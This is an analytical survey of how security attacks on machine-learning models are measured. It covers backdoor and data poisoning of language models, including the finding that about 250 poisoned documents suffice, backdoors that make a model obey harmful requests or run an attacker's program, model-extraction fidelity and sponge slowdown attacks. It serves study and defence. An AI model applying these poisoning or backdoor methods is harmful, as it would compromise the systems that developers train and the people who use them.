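*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning up to that time. The experiment tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as the 0.1% in a study by Zhang and colleagues. That assumption implied that larger models were harder to poison, because they train on more text.

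They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions and trained each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

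A poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the difference in perplexity between output with and without the trigger, and considered a difference above 50 a clear success.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The table shows these 250 documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each, as shares of the training tokens. The last column shows how many documents of that length would make up 0.1% of the tokens.

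| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The 13-billion-parameter model needed about the same number of poisoned documents as the smallest model. It would have needed over 20 times as many if the poisoned share of the training data determined success. Anthropic's charts of the runs show that output usually collapsed after a model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text. However, with 250 documents, the attack took effect last in the smallest model and raised its perplexity the least.

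Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned samples the model saw was again the main influence on the attack's success. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger that the model handled normally. A backdoor that fires on similar phrases is easier to discover by accident.

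The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and summarised the results with a fitted formula:

attack success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For 50% success, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 20 out of 100,000. The count hardly changes, while the share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the data about as well, so this one is unreliable outside the tested range.

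One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Another is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to teach the model a different response to it. But the number needed is not always 250. When Souly and colleagues changed how strongly each example altered GPT-3.5 Turbo during fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90.

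The experiment is limited because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make such a model steal data. Later training may also remove the backdoors. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the German-switching model on 2,000 examples of the correct behaviour, attack success fell almost to zero.

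### Medical misinformation

Even a very small share of false claims in training data can harm a model without any trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors but matched unpoisoned models on standard benchmarks, so clean accuracy was as poor an indicator of poisoning as it is for backdoor attacks.

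In a training run of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, more than twice the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The dose is also larger than it looks because the attack targeted only selected medical concepts, leaving others as controls. Some concepts, such as the names of specific medicines, are rare in The Pile, according to the study's supplement. A tiny share of all text can therefore be a large share of the text about one medicine, just as 0.1% of all images can be 1% of the cat images. The study didn't test the same number of false articles in datasets of different sizes, so it supports concern about small shares but doesn't show whether the share or the count matters more.

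### Where a fixed count fails

Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful backdoor in models of up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did this at least once in 32 tries.

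With 0.1% of the data poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents), the 4-billion-parameter agent failed this test on 93% of prompts when the trigger was a certain kind of folder name. With 250 documents, attack success was 0% in all five combinations of model size and trigger that Hu and colleagues tried. Larger counts gave inconsistent results. With 50,000 documents and a trigger made of rare characters, success was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Each result at these lower counts comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

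This suggests that 250 documents are too few for a complex backdoor that has to survive further training, at least in small models. It doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' main result, because they measured a simpler behaviour immediately after pretraining.

Other experiments disagree about what determines success:

- *The 'Sure' Trap* supports a fixed count. Its threshold of about 50 examples held for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.
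- *Phantom Transfer* (2026) supports a fixed share. In an attack that influenced how often a model mentioned Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000.
- *ToxScreen* found no clear pattern by model size. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked almost every time in models of 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. That same model was among the easiest to backdoor into obeying forbidden requests.

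The evidence on model size is also mixed after further training on clean data. Hu and colleagues found higher attack success in larger models. Graf and colleagues found that their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The difference may arise because Graf and colleagues planted an opinion rather than a triggered action, but neither trend can safely be extrapolated to much larger models.

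### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean data strengthens the poison. Both ways of counting assume that clean data either weakens poison or leaves it unchanged.

Clarke and colleagues told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 examples without a word of German. Earlier research had found that a model can pass a trait to another copy of itself through data unrelated to that trait. But when Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy on these lists alone, it never answered in German.

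They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The poisoned share of the training data fell from 100% to under 5%, and attack success rose from 0% to 72%. The new copy answered Michael's ordinary questions mostly in German, and everyone else's in English. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still had no effect, so longer training did not cause the increase.

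With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the dose-response curve rises and then falls:

| Poisoned share | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 58.7% |
| 100% | 0% |

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that, in the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always occur together. The model can attribute the German to either, and tends to choose the task because it is the more prominent feature. Clean examples show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that the copy acquires is

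L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. The second figure is close to the measured 72%, but this isn't a real test, because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration.

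The effect does not depend on a hidden signal between copies of a model. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding 9,000 clean images to 500 poisoned ones raised attack success from 10% to 61%. But the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

Their experiments covered two small language models and one simple classifier, and none involved pretraining. Enough poison could also work alone, as about 50,000 poisoned lists did on another model, Gemma 3 4B. Even so, a tester who trains a model on a suspicious dataset alone could wrongly conclude that the dataset is harmless.

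In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and received a refusal. Contrasting data of this kind strengthened the backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, so the same number of poisoned examples might have less effect without it.

### Why owners cannot measure the share

Testers know the poisoning percentage in an experiment because they added the poison, but the owner of a real dataset has no record of which data was poisoned. A false medical claim looks the same whether someone planted it or made it by mistake, and a reader would find nothing wrong with Clarke and colleagues' number lists.

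Automatic detectors give inconsistent counts. *SAGE* (2026) compares four of them on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs to which testers had added 250 poisoned images. For one type of attack, the average results were:

| Detector | Images removed | Of these, really poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 187 | 126 |
| Deep k-NN | 220 | 78 |
| EPIC | 40,036 | 87 |

The fourth, Meta-Sift, removed 1,000 images, hardly any of them poisoned. Deep k-NN's total was the closest to the true number, 250, but only because it wrongly flagged nearly as many clean images as it missed poisoned ones. An owner who didn't know the true number could not tell which total to believe.

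False alarms are an even bigger problem with language models, because poisoned documents can be far rarer than malware. If a dataset of 260 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a detector that finds all 250 with a false-positive rate of 0.1% also flags about 260,000 harmless documents.

Owners can more easily estimate their exposure, meaning how much of the data outsiders could have altered. Graf and colleagues estimated this for web page comments and found comment sections on 3.4% of sampled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The estimate applies to one open set of filters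 and does not measure how much poison the data already contains.

An owner can also poison copies of the dataset by known amounts and measure how much poisoning the model tolerates. This is practical for a small classifier, where a certificate may also guarantee a minimum tolerance. For a large language model, each amount tested could require another full training run.

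## Copying experiments: extraction fidelity

In model extraction, an attacker usually sends the original model many inputs, records its answers and trains a copy on them. Researchers test this by attacking a model they control, so they can give both models the same new inputs and compare the answers.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three possible goals for an attacker copying a model: task accuracy (giving correct answers on the original model's task), fidelity (matching the original's answers on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution) and functional equivalence (matching the original's answers on every possible input).

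They measure fidelity by label agreement, which compares only each model's top answer:

fidelity = (test inputs on which both models choose the same label) / (all test inputs)

Two models' accuracies leave their fidelity wide open. Suppose an original is right on 90 of 100 inputs and a copy on 88. Their agreement depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

| | Greatest overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
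| Both right | 88 | 78 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 10 | 0 |
| Only the original right | 2 | 12 |
| Only the copy right | 0 | 10 |
| Fidelity | 98% | 78% |

A thief who wants to run a cheaper rival service needs accuracy, because copied mistakes only make the service worse. An attacker preparing an evasion attack instead needs fidelity, because inputs that fool the copy are useful only if they also fool the original. The share that do is called transferability. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* and found that transferability is hard to compare between studies. Twelve of the papers reported it, but the largest permitted change to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger changes transfer more easily.

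A copy can be more accurate than its original. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93.6% accurate. After 45,000 queries, the copy had an accuracy of 96.7% and a fidelity of 93.5%. The extra accuracy probably came from ImageNet, since the copy started from a network already trained on it and the original did not. This copy would suit a thief very well, but it gave the same answer as the original on only 21% of the images that the original got wrong, compared with 98% of those it got right.

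Fidelity depends partly on how accurate the original model is. When attackers copied three models using the same network design and the original training images, fidelity was slightly below the original's accuracy each time. Agreement on the original's mistakes varied much more, from 21% to 51%, so it is worth reporting separately.

### How the test changes the score

The choice of test inputs can change fidelity by tens of percentage points. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of clothing pictures, giving the attacker the original's exact training set-up:

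| Test inputs | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 93.4% |
| Pictures altered to fool the original | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 60.2% |

Starting with the original's random weights and keeping its order of training examples raised the first figure only to 93.7%. Tiny variations in the graphics chip's calculations caused the remaining differences. Training on a model's answers is therefore unlikely to produce an exact copy, even for an attacker with these advantages.

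For someone planning an evasion attack, the 67.1% is more relevant than the 93.4%. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, recommends also testing the copy on inputs spread evenly across the full range the original model accepts. Ordinary test data may never reach some branches of a decision tree, so a copy could get those branches wrong and still score highly.

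Attackers can misjudge their own success for the same reason. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, the attacker queried the original with 45,000 computer-generated images. The copy's fidelity was 92.9% on other generated images but only 77.3% on real CIFAR-10 images. With CINIC-10, a harder set of real images, the attacker would have underestimated the copy's fidelity, measuring 77.9% when it was 89.6% on CIFAR-10.

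Comparing probabilities can also give a different result from comparing labels. Suppose two models sort pictures into cats and dogs:

| Picture | Original's probability of "cat" | Copy's probability of "cat" | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51% | 49% | No |
| Second | 99% | 51% | Yes |

Label agreement counts the first picture as a failure and the second as a success, although the copy is far closer to the original on the first. Labels are enough for someone who only needs the final decision, but probabilities matter more to someone using the copy to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, because such attacks rely on the model's confidence.

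High average agreement also doesn't show which individual cases differ. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a fidelity of about 96%. They then made 5,000 variants of the copy by randomly switching off about 1% of its neurons. Each variant disagreed with the copy on at most about 4% of the X-rays, but at least one variant disagreed with it on 30% of them. The 30% figure is partly due to the large number of variants, and all of them came from a single extraction. Still, two equally faithful copies could give wrong answers for different patients. The gap between results for Black and white people also varied among copies of a classifier that predicts income.

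### Copies trained on the original's answers

Jagielski and colleagues' largest target was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker had 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and used this classifier to label them. The copy's fidelity was 96.2% when measured on the top five labels instead of only the first. But a network of the same design, trained on ImageNet's public labels without querying the original, reached 95.1%, so the queries added about one percentage point. Two good models for the same task will agree most of the time anyway, so a fidelity score needs a baseline from a model trained without access to the original.

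With fewer labels, the training method makes a large difference. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues compared ordinary training with a semi-supervised method, which also learns from pictures that the attacker never sent to the original:

| Queries | Fidelity, ordinary training | Fidelity, semi-supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.6% | 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.0% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 | 87.4% | 94.0% |

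The semi-supervised attacker did better with 250 queries than the attacker using ordinary training did with 4,000. An owner who had tested only ordinary training might have limited each customer to 1,000 queries and expected copies to be poor.

Protecting a model against evasion may make it easier to copy. *Careful What You Wish For* tested this with nine house-number classifiers, one trained normally and eight whose training also included images altered by evasion attacks. The attacker queried each classifier with shrunken ImageNet pictures, recorded the probabilities it returned, and trained a different type of network on the pictures and probabilities. The last column averages the eight published results.

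| Queries | Fidelity, normal original | Average fidelity, eight robustly trained originals |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.5% | 62.3% |
| 25,000 | 72.0% | 75.6% |
| 50,000 | 84.8% | 86.1% |

Robust training seems to make a model somewhat easier to copy when the attacker has few queries, but the advantage nearly disappears at 50,000 queries. The evidence is thin because there is only one result per model and budget. Two of the eight models also have identical figures at both smaller budgets, which looks like a transcription error in the published table, though leaving one out would hardly change the averages. Copies of robust models also resisted evasion better than copies of the normal one, so the attacker gains some of the original model's protection.

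### Recovering the weights directly

An attacker can sometimes calculate a network's weights instead of training a copy. The method relies on a common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. If the attacker changes the network's input steadily in one direction, the output follows a straight line until some neuron switches on or off, where the line bends. For a network with one layer of such neurons, Jagielski and colleagues use these steps:

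1. Search along a line of inputs for the bends, each of which belongs to one neuron.
2. At each bend, change the input values slightly and measure how the slope changes. This gives the neuron's incoming weights, apart from their scale and a plus or minus sign.
3. Send further queries to settle the sign. The scale does not affect the network's behaviour.
4. Solve a set of linear equations for the weights of the final layer.

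They tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits. The copy of a 12,500-parameter network agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images after about 150,000 queries. The copy of a 100,000-parameter network disagreed on two images after about 1.2 million queries. Combining the calculation with some training gave 99.3% fidelity for a network with 400,000 parameters. Each attack took about 12 queries per parameter. At that rate, copying a model with a billion parameters would take about 12 billion queries, and the method does not work on deeper networks.

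Matching every label still doesn't prove functional equivalence, because the scores behind the labels may differ. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, use a stricter definition. An original f and a copy g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if, for an input x drawn from that set,

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

For example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the outputs may differ by more than 0.01 on at most one input in 1,000. With δ = 0, the outputs differ by at most ε on every input.

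Their improved attack recovers deeper networks one layer at a time. It copied a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's worst error on any input was about 0.00000003. The earlier attack's worst error on a network of that size was about 34, although its copy had matched the original's labels on 99.98% of digit images.

For both attacks, the attacker must be able to submit arbitrary inputs and see very precise numerical scores. Carlini and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's design. Returning only labels defeats Jagielski and colleagues' version, but it isn't a general defence. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), researchers showed at the Eurocrypt 2025 conference that labels alone can be enough, with effort that grows only moderately with the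 network's size. But the same paper found that a neuron that is almost always switched on can block the attack, and that catching it switched off becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. The experiments also remain small. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) tests its label-only method on targets such as LeNet-5, an image classifier from the 1990s.

### What replaces label agreement for language models

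Label agreement does not work for free text, because a language model may word its answer differently each time, and even two answers from the original would often not match. Researchers instead measure how well the copy performs on benchmarks, how similar its text is to the original's, or how closely particular weights recovered by the attacker match the original's.

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks under matched conditions. Each attack used 1,000 queries to train an 8-billion-parameter model to copy a 70-billion-parameter one. They measured average accuracy on six benchmarks and used BERTScore to measure the similarity of answers to open-ended prompts. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so paraphrases can score well. They rescaled it so that unrelated texts score about 0 and identical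 ones score 1.

| Attack | Benchmark accuracy | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 |

Model Leeching nearly matched the best attack in accuracy but ranked last in similarity. It trains the copy only on the final answers taken from the original's responses, so the copy can solve the tasks without sounding like the original. QEDKS trains on complete responses and produced the most similar text, but its copy was less accurate. A single combined score would hide this difference, and any weighting of the two measures would be arbitrary because some attackers want a capable model and others want to imitate a particular assistant.

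It is easy to mistake similar style for copied ability. Suppose the original answers an arithmetic question with a polite opening, five numbered steps and the correct total. A copy that produces the same opening and nearly the same steps, but the wrong total, would get a high similarity score and be useless for arithmetic. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of queries from 100 to 10,000, the QEDKS copies stayed similar to the original but became less accurate. The SeqKD copies stayed about as accurate, but their similarity dropped sharply at 10,000 queries.

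Benchmark accuracy has a different problem, which is that it includes everything the copy could do before the attack. A better measure is the share of the gap that the attack closed:

gap closed = (copy's score − starting model's score) / (original's score − starting model's score)

If the starting model scores 40%, the copy 70% and the original 80%, the copy has 87.5% of the original's score but has closed only 75% of the gap between the starting model and the original. *D-Skill* (2026) reports the share of the gap closed for ordinary distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one with no theft involved. Written instructions drawn from the work of a larger OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, closed 83.4% of the gap for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna on spreadsheet tasks and 94.6% on simulated household tasks. Much of a benchmark gap can therefore close without changing the smaller model's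 weights.

An average over several benchmarks can also hide which abilities the attacker copied. In the comparison of six attacks, GAD had the lowest average accuracy but the highest score (86.05%) on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Model Leeching scored lowest on GSM8K (77.48%) but highest on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 63.35% to GAD's 35.10%.

Some attackers try to recover part of the model itself. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes this from copying a language model's behaviour, and cites an attack that recovered a complete projection layer, which converts the model's internal state into scores for each possible next token. The natural measure is the numerical error in the recovered weights. Even recovering the layer perfectly would not give the attacker a working copy, since the rest of the model would be missing.

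Training-data extraction is a separate attack, in which someone gets a model to reveal text or records it was trained on. Its metrics include how many training passages the model reproduces word for word and how reliably an attacker can tell whether a given record was in the training set. Neither can be inferred from fidelity. An attacker could copy a medical chatbot's behaviour closely without learning any patient's name, or obtain a credit card number from a model they can't copy.

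### Queries and cost

A fidelity score means little without the number of queries used to reach it. *SoK* recommends plotting fidelity against queries and comparing the number of queries that different attacks need to reach the same fidelity. The count should include any queries the attacker used to check the copy. Evaluators should also state whether they counted requests or runs of the model, because a single request for an explanation can make the system run the model many times.

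The number of queries relative to the size of the original's training set helps show how demanding an attack is. In the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, most attacks used at most one query per training example, but attacks without any real images often used 100 or more. Few published results are directly comparable, because attackers also differed in what data they had, what the original returned and whether they knew its design. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers by these assumptions, and the largest group had at most 11 papers.

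In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose stating two budgets for language models: the total number of queries and the number of different prompts. Good prompts can be harder to obtain than additional answers, and an attacker with few prompts can send each one several times and keep the best response. They also ask researchers to state what the interface allows. Many companies have stopped returning the probability of each token, partly because these probabilities help with copying.

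A copy's accuracy also depends on what the attacker does with the answers after collecting them. Libon and colleagues examined a defence that alters a model's responses to make them worse training material. Deleting repetitive passages from those responses made the copies much more accurate, with no extra queries. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, gave more weight to the most useful responses during training, which raised the copies' accuracy against leading defences by about half.

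These figures are easier to interpret alongside the money and computing time that copying took. *D-Skill*'s instructions for the spreadsheet tasks cost $3.28 to produce from 99 training tasks. In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), generating the larger model's answers took about 50 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and training the smaller model on them with a basic method took about 10. A more elaborate method, which trained the smaller model on its own answers, took 197 hours.

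Suppose one attack reaches 95% fidelity with 4 million queries and another reaches 90% with 10,000. At a tenth of a cent per query, the first costs $4,000 and the second $10. If training a comparable model from scratch costs $3,000, a thief has no financial reason to use the first attack. Someone planning to evade a bank's fraud detector might still pay for its higher fidelity.

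## Slowdown experiments: sponge-attack degradation

A sponge attack makes a model use far more time, energy or computation than normal, often without changing its answers. It works only if inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of these resources. Many systems have this property because their designers made them use less on easy inputs.

### Why some inputs cost more than others

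*Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 published attacks and the feature each one exploits. Most exploit activation sparsity, early exits, candidate boxes or output length.

Activation sparsity is the share of zeros among the values passed between a network's layers. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, since the result is always zero. A sponge attack can use inputs that produce fewer zeros, so that these chips skip fewer multiplications and use more energy. Ordinary graphics processors mostly do not skip zeros, so this attack matters mainly on specialised chips.

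A network with early exits can stop partway through if its confidence in its answer is already high. An input that keeps that confidence low has to go through every layer.

An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects, then removes the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. In common versions of this step, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so ten times as many boxes can need about a hundred times as many comparisons.

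A language model writes one token at a time until it produces a stop signal, so a prompt that delays the signal increases computation. Reasoning models can also write thousands of tokens before they start their answer. Odd spelling adds computation too, because it splits the input into more tokens. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), who introduced these attacks in *Sponge Examples*, note that a tokenizer using a common English dictionary splits "Athazagoraphobia" into four tokens, but into seven if the word contains one typing mistake.

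### The amplification factor

Gu and colleagues measure an attack's effect with the amplification factor:

amplification factor = M(attacked input) / median of M over matched ordinary inputs

Here M is the tester's chosen measure of resource use, such as seconds, joules, operations or tokens. Suppose an attack question makes a chatbot write 4,000 tokens, while five matched questions get answers of 180, 190, 200, 230 and 900 tokens. The median is 200, so the factor is 20. Dividing by the mean, 340, would give about 12 because of the one long answer. If the attacker made the input by altering an ordinary one, the tester divides by M for the original instead.

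Matched inputs are similar in size and task, and run on the same model, settings and hardware with the same number of simultaneous requests. Otherwise a tester could compare a ten-page prompt with a one-line prompt and mistake the extra time a long input takes for the effect of an attack. But testers must not match on the quantity the attack targets, such as answer length. If they compared the 4,000-token answer only with other 4,000-token answers, the slowdown factor would be 1.

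The ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero. For example, if a detector finds nothing on an empty road but 500 false objects in an attacked image, the factor is 500/0. Adding a small number to the denominator makes the result depend on the number chosen, since 0.1 would give a factor of 5,000 and 0.001 would give 500,000. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the absolute change, in this case 500 objects. The ratio can also mislead when the baseline is very small, since going from one object to ten is a factor of 10 but adds hardly any work.

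A small factor can also mean a large absolute increase in energy use. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) tests attacks on spiking neural networks, which send signals as brief pulses. One fixed pattern, applied to every input of a gesture-recognition network, raised the number of pulses by a factor of 1.05 and the number of operations by a factor of 1.09. According to Gu and colleagues, this network had the smallest factor for operations in the study but the largest absolute increase in estimated energy, because it used the most energy before the attack.

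Different costs and different machines give different factors for the same attack. Shumailov and colleagues ran one set of attacked sentences through an English-to-German translation model on several kinds of hardware:

| Hardware | Factor for time | Factor for energy |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | 43 | 41 |
| Ordinary processor | 26 | 34 |
| Simulated zero-skipping chip | not measured | 36 |

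A processor can draw more power when it works harder, so energy use can rise faster than time. Increases in operation or token counts can differ even more from the increase in time, because total time also includes work that the attack doesn't change.

Some studies report the ratio of output length to prompt length instead, which is not an amplification factor. ReasoningBomb, an attack on reasoning models, has a reported ratio of 286.7, but Gu and colleagues note that its outputs were only six to seven times as long as ordinary ones. An ordinary prompt of the same length would therefore have a ratio of 41 to 48.

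### The original sponge study

Shumailov and colleagues searched for expensive inputs by a form of artificial evolution. They started with random texts, measured the cost of each, combined and altered the most expensive ones, and repeated the process. They summarise the result for language models as a frequent increase of about 30 times in both time and energy, but the factor varied widely between tasks. These are some of their energy figures for a graphics processor, with inputs of at most 50 characters:

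| Task | Random text | Sponge attack |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 13.5 | 26.6 |
| Translating English to French | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Translating English to German (2018 model) | 1.4 | 30.8 |
| Translating English to Russian | 2.8 | 26.4 |

Random input produced half of the effect on the pronoun task. It had very little effect on the German translator, so most of the effect there came from the search.

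The strength of the attacks also depended on access to the target. When Shumailov and colleagues sent three other translators the sentences that had slowed one translator by a factor of 26 to 43, time and energy use rose by factors of only 1.6 to 3.3.

They then attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service without knowing how it worked. An ordinary text took about 1 millisecond, while the slowest 50-character text they found took about 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long. The service returned translations thousands of characters long. All four runs of the search found very slow texts.

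The very short baseline time accounts for much of that factor. On the researchers' own graphics processor, ordinary translations took between about 0.05 and 0.3 seconds, so six seconds would be only 20 to 120 times as long. The factor also compares the slowest attacked text with the average ordinary one, so it describes the worst case the attacker found rather than a typical attacked request.

### Re-tests of the original results

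The effect on image classifiers was much smaller. Shumailov and colleagues measured 1% to 3% more energy, and only in a simulator, because the differences were too small to observe reliably on real graphics processors. One of the classifiers, ResNet-18, had little room for a larger increase because it already used 87% of the energy it would need on a chip that didn't skip zeros. Even an image that produced no zeros could add at most about 15%.

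Te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *The SkipSponge Attack*, report that they failed to reproduce the original study's results and that its complete code was not public. They do not specify which results they tried to reproduce or give figures for their attempt. The 3% maximum is the original study's finding, though Gu and colleagues attribute it to *The SkipSponge Attack*.

Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, had more success. They rebuilt both of the original attacks on image classifiers and measured the share of non-zero values after the layers that produce most of the zeros. Averaged over seven classifiers, their results were within 0.04 of the original ones. They also found that a nearly uniform image, close to a single flat colour, works about as well as a carefully optimised one:

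| Input to ResNet-18 | Share of non-zero values |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 59% |
| Rebuilt sponge attacks | 67% |
| Nearly uniform images | 71% |

The replication evidence for image classifiers is therefore mixed. In their re-test, Müller and Quiring found support for the mechanism but did not measure energy or time, so the 1% to 3% figure is still based on simulation. Shumailov and colleagues warn that time and energy sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10 between two similar servers, which would make exact replication difficult even with the full code.

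The large effect on translators is better supported because other researchers found a similar one with a different attack. Gu and colleagues' NMTSloth changes as little as one character or token of a sentence to make the translator keep generating output. On CPUs, it increased the latency of three public translation systems by 85% to 3,153%, or to about 1.9 to 33 times the original.

### Sponge poisoning

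An attacker who can influence training can increase a model's energy use and latency for every user, without altering any inputs later. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a model, then checks the finished model's accuracy but not its energy use.

Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its prediction error. The dishonest trainer adds a second goal for some of the training samples:

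quantity to minimise = prediction error − λ × estimated number of non-zero values

The constant λ sets how much weight training gives to increasing energy use. The network learns to give correct answers while producing as few zeros as possible, which reduces the energy a chip can save by skipping zeros.

Gu and colleagues reported that controlling 5% to 15% of the training updates raised energy use by a factor of up to about 1.57 in simulation and changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points. Cinà and colleagues found that the exact percentage of updates controlled hardly mattered.

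Te Lintelo and colleagues ran the published sponge-poisoning code on 15 combinations of model and dataset. They measured energy as a share of what the same network would use without zero-skipping. This share rose by 38.6% for one image classifier, but by only 0.1% for a network that generates handwritten digits. Some models also lost more accuracy than the three points lost in the original study. One road-sign classifier's accuracy fell from 88% to 74%, which a customer who checked accuracy would probably notice.

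The paper's own attack, SkipSponge, changes a few constants in a trained model instead of retraining it. It needs less than 1% of the training data and raised the same energy measure by 1.4% to 13.1%.

All these energy figures come from simulators. Te Lintelo and colleagues point out that none of the zero-skipping chips discussed in the earlier sponge studies had been built, although Müller and Quiring cite a Samsung phone processor that takes advantage of zeros. They also cite tests by Paul and Kourtellis on real phones, in which sponge poisoning made models 13% slower on average and drained the batteries of cheap phones 15% faster. These effects harm users, but they are far smaller than the headline factors for language models.

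### EVADE's re-test of attacks on object detectors

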